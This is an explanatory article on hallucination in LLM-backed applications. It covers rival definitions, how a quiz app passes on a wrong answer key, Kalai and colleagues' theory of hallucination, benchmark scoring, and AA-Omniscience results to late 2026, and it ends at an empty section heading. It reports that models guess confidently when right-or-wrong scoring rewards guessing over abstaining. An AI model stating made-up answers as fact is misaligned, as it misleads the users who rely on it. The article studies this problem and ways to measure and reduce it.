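# Hallucination in Applications Built on Language Models, and Whether Building an App Reveals Model Quality Better than Benchmarks

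## What hallucination is and how an application passes it on

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from an enormous body of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is true, but some of it is false and reads just as smoothly. A hallucination is a false or made-up statement that a language model presents as true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of the research paper behind the article. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

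An LLM-backed application, such as a customer-service chat, a contract summariser or a quiz generator, is a product whose output depends on calls to a model. If the model hallucinates, the user receives the falsehood under the product's name. This raises the questions of how far hallucination prevents products from being reliable and what builders can do about it. Model developers publish scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks. Someone who builds a product on a model sees different evidence of its quality, and it is not obvious which evidence is better.

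### Rival uses of the word

Researchers have never agreed on one meaning for "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once models began to answer questions without a document, the word also came to mean fluent text that was wrong about the world.

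These meanings can conflict. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

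Their remedy is to have everyone state three things: a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). One then splits the model's output into separate claims, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false in the reference world under that policy. In one of their examples, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature answers Haruki Murakami. The reference world is the official prize record, which overrides the model's memory, but the model has no access to the record and answers from memory. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues ask application developers in particular to state their reference world. For a trivia game, the natural choice is the real world on the day of play.

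Three kinds of error often go by the same name and are worth keeping apart, because they call for different repairs.

An outdated fact was true when the model learned it but no longer is. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021, which has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an answer is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. Correcting it requires newer information. The paper also does not count any other statement as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it. That seems too forgiving for a quiz, since a popular myth copied faithfully from the training data is still a false answer.

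In a reasoning slip, the model has the facts it needs but draws the wrong conclusion from them. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), a study of model-written questions in data science courses, reports such errors with negative indices, which in programming count positions back from the end of a list. The model invented no facts there, but some researchers count reasoning errors as hallucination too. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) includes "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is correct but the reasoning that led to it is faulty, so a user who reads only the finished answer could not detect the error.

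A summary can also contradict its source. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article reporting that a company missed analysts' revenue expectations, and a summary reporting that it exceeded them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this "faithfulness hallucination" and uses the term "factuality hallucination" only for conflict with world knowledge. Anyone can check a summary against its source, but a quiz answer given from memory comes with no source to check.

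A model can also summarise a false source faithfully. In December 2024 Google's AI-written search overview falsely announced a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* and gave a release date. One of its sources was a fan-fiction wiki. The programmer Simon Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* includes an entry on the case. Readers objected that the model had only summarised what Google's system had given it. Willison accepted the point about the model but still called it hallucination by the overview system as a whole, because the system was making untrue statements about the world. That usage is sensible for studying applications, but the fault may lie in the search results, and a better model might not fix it.

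Mike Caulfield, who writes on checking online information, complained that the word "hallucination" "has become nearly worthless" because people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary, when it used to mean things made up out of nothing. Willison quoted him in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?* (2025). The taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) supports his complaint, since it counts a response of the wrong length or tone as a hallucination. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* objects to the metaphor instead. When Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there, a sense that normally works has failed him, but a chatbot has no such sense to fail, because nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. This objection is about what causes false statements, so one can accept it and still count them in the same way.

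To measure the confusion, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, collected all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

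On a question with one right answer, a model can be right, be wrong or abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Only the wrong answers can be hallucinations. The distinction matters for products because abstaining may disappoint users but doesn't mislead them.

Kim and colleagues also classify hallucinations by asking the same question with different wording, instructions, or randomness settings. If any version produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, whereas confident wrong answers every time suggest that the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. About ten rewordings were enough to give stable labels, but the result depends on which rewordings are tried, so another one may still produce the right answer when knowledge appears to be missing. The test still gives a builder a rough guide to whether a better prompt could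 help or whether the model needs outside information. Giving the model search results or documents and asking it to answer from them is called grounding. Without grounding, the model answers closed-book, from what it learned in training.

### One quiz question, from topic to screen

Mete Atamel and Marc Cohen, developer advocates at Google, built a quiz app called Quizaic and described the work in a 2024 talk, *Lessons learned building a GenAI powered app*. An app of this kind has few parts, so it is easy to follow one question through them.

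Suppose a player types "Nobel Prizes" and asks for five questions. The application's code inserts the topic into a prompt, a block of instructions that the builder wrote in advance. The prompt might ask for five multiple-choice questions, each with four options and the correct one marked. The code then makes the model call, sending the prompt to the company that runs the model and waiting for the reply. If the builder has added no search results or documents, the model works closed-book.

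The model returns text, which the application has to parse, or turn into data it can display. Builders usually ask for the text in JSON, a standard format in which every piece of data has a label. In 2024 this step often failed. Atamel and Cohen warned of malformed JSON and empty replies, and advised builders to try again and keep the user informed. Model providers have since taken over much of the work. The builder writes a schema, a formal description of the reply's structure, and the provider's system makes the model follow it. According to Google's *Structured outputs* guide, a schema can set the minimum and maximum number of items in a list. Setting both to five for the questions and to four for each question's options fixes those counts, and a few lines of ordinary code can confirm them.

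Suppose one of the five questions asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The options are Jon Fosse, Haruki Murakami, Annie Ernaux and Olga Tokarczuk, and the model has marked Murakami as correct. The question passes every format check because it has four different options and the marked answer is one of them. The app then shows a red cross to any player who picks Fosse, the actual winner.

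The code could not have prevented this, because it has no record of who won. Google's guide tells developers to prepare for output that is "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect", and OpenAI's guide to its own version of the feature, *Structured outputs*, warns that replies can still contain mistakes. It adds that because the model always tries to fill the schema, input unrelated to the schema can itself produce hallucinations. A player who enters a meaningless topic may well get five well-formed questions about it. Atamel and Cohen likewise note in their advice on testing that it is easy to check that a quiz has five questions with four answers each, but much harder to check that it is really about history or that the marked answer is correct.

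Some applications check each question before displaying it by using a validator, a second model call that judges the answer the first one produced. Atamel and Cohen split each question into four statements, one for each option, and asked a model to label each statement true or false. A good validator would reject the Murakami question. But the validator is also a language model, and it may approve the mistake if it has the same gap in its knowledge. They concluded that greater accuracy ultimately requires grounding, for example in Google Search.

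Trivia shows these problems unusually clearly because the model writes both the question and the answer key. A single error can spoil both, and the application has nothing independent to check them against. The scoring guide in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a study of model-written mathematics questions, requires "exactly one defensible correct answer". A question with two options that both fit fails that standard even if the model gets no fact wrong. In the data science study, some questions had no correct option and others had two defensible ones. About two thirds of the questions fell short of the researchers' objectives, but that figure includes questions whose only fault was being too trivial, so it is not an error rate.

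Players also notice errors that a reader of a long generated essay might miss. Somebody who knows that Fosse won, and loses a point for saying so, finds the error without looking for it. But players notice only when they already know the answer, so a wrong answer key on an obscure question can stay in the game for a long time.

### Benchmark scores and what a builder sees

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. In the simplest case, each model answers several hundred questions and is scored on the percentage that match an answer key. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report such scores as if they were the ability itself, so a model that scores high on mathematics problems is taken to be good at mathematics. That is an inference, because the questions are only a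 sample of those one could have asked. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of existing benchmarks, points out that how the designers chose the sample affects what the score can show. Developers may also tune a model to the test, so that its score rises more than its ability does.

The score also depends on the harness, which is the prompt, tools and code around the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the harness in a test often differs from the one in a real product. A trivia benchmark measures how well a model answers questions that people wrote, but the quiz app also needs the model to write good questions, which is a different skill.

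A builder sees particular outputs, produced in the product's own harness and on topics its users choose. There may be no answer key or accuracy score, only individual wrong answers and complaints. This evidence can also change. Atamel and Cohen found that the same prompt to the same model could give different output, and that an update to the model could change it again.

Working this way is common. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Three quarters of the teams relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, instead of formal benchmarks. Some kept an old model running because a newer one broke their product. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers'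 professional networks, and a quiz app is simpler than most agents, so the percentages may not generalize. The practice matches the advice in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) to measure a model inside the application, in the configuration that will be used.

This does not make building an app a better test of a model than a benchmark, because a builder often sees few cases, has no fixed set of questions to repeat on the next model, and can easily mistake a bad prompt for a bad model.

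"Building an app" with a model can also mean having the model write the program's code, which gives a different kind of evidence about the model. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, points out that if a model's code calls a function that does not exist, the programmer gets an error message as soon as the code runs. False prose produces no error message, so somebody has to check the facts. Willison adds that code can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing, so the programmer has to test it by hand. If someone has a model write a quiz app and the app runs, they have learned something about the model's programming ability. But later calls, perhaps to a different model, will generate the questions that players see, and the working code is no evidence that the answers to those questions are right.

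## Theory of why models state falsehoods and how test scoring encourages it

The research paper behind OpenAI's article on Adam Kalai's dissertation explains hallucination in two parts. First, during pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and doing this well leads to some false statements. Second, most of the tests that developers later use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". The paper came out as a preprint in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added a new experiment and published the revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

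### From judging statements to writing them

Training text contains falsehoods, and models copy some of them. Kalai and colleagues show that a model fitted to text containing only true statements will still make errors. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents word for word. But pretraining aims to give each possible piece of text the probability it has in the language at large, and neither of these models does that.

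The proof compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, and shows that a model which judges badly must also write badly. It starts from a finite set of plausible statements, divided into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Half the items in an imaginary judging test are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns every statement a probability. If that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as judged valid, and otherwise as judged an error. The share of items the model gets wrong is its misclassification rate. The theorem is then:

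error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model, writing freely, produces a statement from E. The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it rates above the threshold and the total probability those statements have in the source of the training text.

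The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold adds more than 1/|E| to the error rate but only 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, which produces the factor of two. Below the threshold, the misclassified items are true statements to which the model assigns low probability. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must be on false ones.

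The argument therefore depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where the average forecast chance of rain should at least match the share of days on which it rains. They argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling all its above-threshold probabilities up or down. OpenAI's preprint also reprints graphs showing that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

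For example, suppose a person's birthday does not appear in the model's training data. Of the 365 possible statements, 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. Only the true date is misclassified, but it makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

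A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors if that reply counts as valid. The theorem still holds in this case. The model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the source text, which states the birthday, so δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero, where it rules nothing out. A model can therefore avoid these errors, but only by departing from its training text.

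### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. If a fifth of the birthday notices collected so far concern people who appear only once, then roughly a fifth of the next notices will probably concern people who have not appeared at all. A model may correctly reproduce a birthday that appeared once in training. The unavoidable errors are on birthdays that never appeared, and the singleton rate helps estimate how many of those there are.

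With a probability of at least 99%, the floor is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 20% and m is 364. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a calibrated model errs on at least about 18% of birthday questions. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model errs on about 20% of them, so the lower bound is close to the best that such a model can do. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is so large that the lower bound falls below zero.

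Country capitals appear over and over in training text. Their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that there is only one way to write it. Many trivia facts are less arbitrary than that, since someone who has forgotten which novelist won a prize can still rule out some candidates. The theorem also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, as it surely does in a quiz on a minor subject.

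The singleton rate also fails to explain some well-known hallucinations. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few publications should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate sets only a minimum for errors, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database. They explain letter-counting mistakes in a similar way. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes spelling questions harder. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and gave the correct answer, 1.

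Miao and Kearns tested the singleton result in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately worsened calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results agree with the theorem, including its surprising implication that worse calibration means fewer errors. But the simulations were small and artificial, and singletons in a commercial model's training text are hard to count.

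### Why a model gains by guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and truthful, which reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by giving it and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

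"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing a hallucination could earn 5 or 6.

A builder who chooses a model by accuracy can end up with the one that makes more false statements. Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, nearly four times GPT-5-mini's 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against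 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first run had come from its abstentions.

The remedy, long used in school exams, is to take off points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has probability c of being right, answering earns c − (1−c) × t/(1−t) points on average. This is positive exactly when c is greater than t.

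With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 40% it expects −0.2 and should abstain. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model that is 60% sure now expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer. (OpenAI's preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

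Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also want questions to state the penalty, so that a model can take it into account. They want the main benchmarks to adopt such scoring because few leaderboards include the specialised hallucination tests.

Their new experiment tests how current scoring affects a safety measure. In February 2026, they put the SimpleQA questions to four models under two conditions. In the first, each model answered once. In the second, it answered twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The last two columns give the scores for the same replies when each error loses 1 point.

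| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's penalised score. A developer watching only accuracy would have rejected it.

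When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores at every penalty from 0 to 9 points. The improvement at zero is less impressive because the model picked the better of its two answers there instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

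This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise a model for abstaining. It is weaker evidence that such scores are the reason today's models hallucinate, since showing that would require training models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Other pressures may also encourage hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the human raters whose preferences guide much of the later training, and who often favour a confident, fluent answer over a hedged one. If their influence is large, changing the benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

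### Whether a finished product must hallucinate

The bound covers only models that remain calibrated to their training text, so this work does not prove that language models will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Later training can break that calibration, and one paragraph of the preprint is headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models fresh from pretraining. It gives the example of a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates.

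Such a system is safe but not very useful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that abstaining on every input trivially prevents hallucination, so what matters is how many inputs a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, shows the trade-off in existing models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its replies and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions, which few quiz players would accept.

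*Innovation* (2026) criticizes the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the later paper builds, for measuring truth only against the source of the training text. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one. The objection applies only partly to the later paper, which allows any set of statements to count as errors. But that paper still assumes that the training text contains no errors, so its mathematics does not cover a popular myth that a model copies from that text. Kalai and colleagues accept that such copying occurs, and expect it to add to the error rate.

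OpenAI's preprint lists more limits. Its scheme treats every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so a biography with one false date counts the same as one with twenty. The scheme also does not account for hedges such as "probably in autumn", or for questions that a model answers correctly in one sense when the user meant another. The *Nature* version adds that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test that states a penalty differs from ordinary use. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because when it finds nothing useful, guessing is still the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring.

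### Errors about facts the model knows

The singleton argument concerns missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead tested how often a model errs even though it has the facts. They paired similar scientists and had a model write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. The tested model saw the description and both names, and had to choose between them. It also answered a separate question about the deciding fact for each scientist. The test had 2,925 items, and the models had no access to search.

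Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Depending on the model and its settings, 36% to 80% of the errors were on items where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the two scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst erred on 3.4% of items.

Those shares can mislead. The 80% came from Gemini, which answered both separate questions correctly on nearly 98% of all items, so most of its few errors were bound to fall among those items. Gemini had also helped to write the test, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the others. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low-effort setting are more informative. It chose the wrong scientist on 19% of the items where it knew both facts and on 40% of the rest, so missing knowledge roughly doubled the risk,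 but the model still made many mistakes when it knew both facts.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to strong associations that override the detail that determines the answer. In their example, a prompt describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Fermi and Einstein as choices. The model may still choose Einstein because text so often links him with relativity. Fame alone does not explain the errors, since every model erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The study observed only the models' answers, so this explanation remains a conjecture. The findings do not affect the error bound, which is only a minimum, and the study did not examine abstention. It does show that missing facts are only part of the problem, and Kim and colleagues found much the same by rewording questions.

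### Questions about things that do not exist

An invented name is the extreme case of a rare fact, because it appears in no training text. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made about 62,000 of them, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining parts of real terms and names. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it arose. Any reply that treated the thing as real counted as a hallucination. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges on a sample.

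Six small, widely used models responded to the whole set. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of its replies and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. None of the models could have learned anything about these names, so the gap must come from how their developers trained them to respond. That fits the second half of Kalai and colleagues' account better than the idea of a fixed minimum hallucination rate. But some of the most careful models were also cautious about real things, so part of their good result reflects a general tendency to decline.

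The wording of the question also mattered. Across the six models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when models were asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. On a subset of invented terms, the same change in wording raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 2.8% to 35.0%. Models seem more likely to assume that a thing exists when the question presupposes it.

Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. Llama 3 70B hallucinated meanings for invented terms 50.9% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the 8B version. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products. They also found that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained correctly, probably because the search found nothing.

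The comparison with real but rare things, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, is the most useful part for trivia. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate of abstaining on invented things correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare things, but at only 0.322 with the rate on common ones. So models that answer questions about invented things tend to answer questions about rare ones too. Some of those answers will be right, so the correlation does not give an error rate for obscure facts.

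### Obscure topics and harder questions

These results suggest that a quiz app is most likely to make errors when a player picks an obscure topic or asks for harder questions, though this is an inference, since none of these studies had models write quizzes. Given a broad topic such as "Nobel Prizes", a model can choose facts that appear often in its training text. A narrow topic prevents this. Asking for harder questions may do the same, because an easy way to make trivia hard for people is to ask about something few people have written about. If the model instead makes a question harder by offering four very similar options, it may choose the wrong one even if it has learned each fact, which is the difficulty Hu and colleagues found.

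An app's design can also encourage a model to guess. A prompt for five questions about a miners' strike presupposes that the strike happened, as Jung and Gonen's riskier questions did. A schema that requires exactly five questions, each with a marked answer, accepts a guess but not an abstention, so the builder has in effect recreated the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues object to.

A builder can choose a different rule. If one wrong answer key cancels out the benefit of three good questions, the break-even confidence is 75%, and the app should accept three or four questions when the player asked for five. Telling the model that threshold may not be enough, because all four models in the SimpleQA experiment still answered too often at the matching penalty of 3 points.

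## Factual question tests of current models

A model's error rate depends on the questions it is asked, because models do worse on rare facts and on questions with false premises. TriviaQA, an early test set released in 2017, has about 95,000 questions that trivia enthusiasts wrote. SimpleQA, the 2024 OpenAI test that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiment, is harder for models and counts abstentions separately from wrong answers.

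A newer test, AA-Omniscience, covers many current models and penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The launch version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded unsuitable ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because that tests knowledge of one web page, not of programming.

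The company also tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. Error rates are therefore much higher than they would be on everyday questions.

Models answer closed-book and give only the answer. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the answer key and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it doesn't know who devised a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply is graded as not attempted, even though Ginet is right.

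Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried. The grader's instructions contain at least one mistake. They require numbers to match the answer key to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the key gives 1.73.

The main result is a net score between −100 and 100:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

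Each error subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives the same penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%, but here the model's instructions don't include the size of the penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, defends the penalty for factual questions on the grounds that a made-up fact helps nobody, while code that doesn't work may still help a programmer.

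Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could rank well on their score by abstaining on every question. It would get 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### The hallucination rate and the errors a user meets

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy, which is the share of all questions it answers correctly, and its hallucination rate:

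hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of the model's answers that are false, which can be very different.

Here are three invented models, each with 1,000 questions and no partially correct answers:

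| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 450 | 100 |
| Wrong | 160 | 22 | 9 |
| Abstained | 160 | 528 | 891 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 4% | 1% |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 19.0% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Net score | 52.0 | 42.8 | 9.1 |

Model A has a hallucination rate of 50%, but fewer than one in five of the answers it gives are wrong. Model C has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, yet its answers are wrong almost twice as often as Model B's. Its rate is low because it abstains on 891 questions, which increases the denominator.

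The share of attempted answers that are wrong is closer to what a user experiences, because a quiz player sees only the questions that the model answered. The number of abstentions also matters, because an app built on Model C would rarely have anything to show.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Model A learns the answers to 100 questions it used to abstain on and makes no new mistakes. It now answers 780 questions correctly and 160 incorrectly, and abstains on 60. Its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 73%, even though the share of its attempted answers that are wrong falls from 19% to 17%.

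This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Model A would earn 9.30 points from these two parts before learning the 100 facts and 9.16 afterwards, although it would answer more questions correctly and make no more errors. The effect is small, but the separate figures are more useful to a builder who wants a model for factual work.

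The launch results include a real case of the same confusion. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, the lowest of any model, and GPT-5 on its high setting had 81%. But Haiku was right on only 16% of the questions and GPT-5 on 39%, so Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. When the models did give an answer, they were wrong about equally often, about 58% of the time for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5, leaving aside partially correct answers.

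Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models like Haiku suit products with search or other tools, because the application can pass to a tool any question the model declines.

### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the test on 27 October 2026. The company removed the questions it had made public and those that no longer separated the models because most models answered them correctly. It also added new questions and revised existing ones that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it because the easy questions are gone, so a drop between versions does not indicate that a model got worse.

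Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave these leading results at the start of November 2026:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The best net score a year earlier, on an easier set of questions, was 4.8, so models have improved a lot at this task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out later in November and is not in these figures.

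The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly. Fable 5.1 has a published accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It was not correct on 32%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 69%. Roughly a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and a little under 5% incorrectly. About 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. Its error rate is therefore 5%, 7% or 11%, depending on whether one divides the number of wrong answers by all questions, by attempted answers or by responses that were not correct. Anyone comparing figures from different reports needs to know which denominator each one uses.

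Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three. Given that rate and a net score of at most 46, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and abstained or gave a partial answer on at least half.

For an application that can discard questions when the model is unsure, these results favour Carbon over Fable 5.1, because fewer of its answers are wrong. The results are less informative for an application that needs an answer every time, because the test's instructions invite the model to abstain and a quiz prompt usually does not. Carbon's advantage might shrink if it had to guess, as GPT-5-mini's advantage over o4-mini did in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment.

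Artificial Analysis asks each model each question only once. This is enough for a stable average, since the scores of a sample of models hardly changed across ten repeat runs at launch. But a model with a stable average may still miss different questions in each run.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

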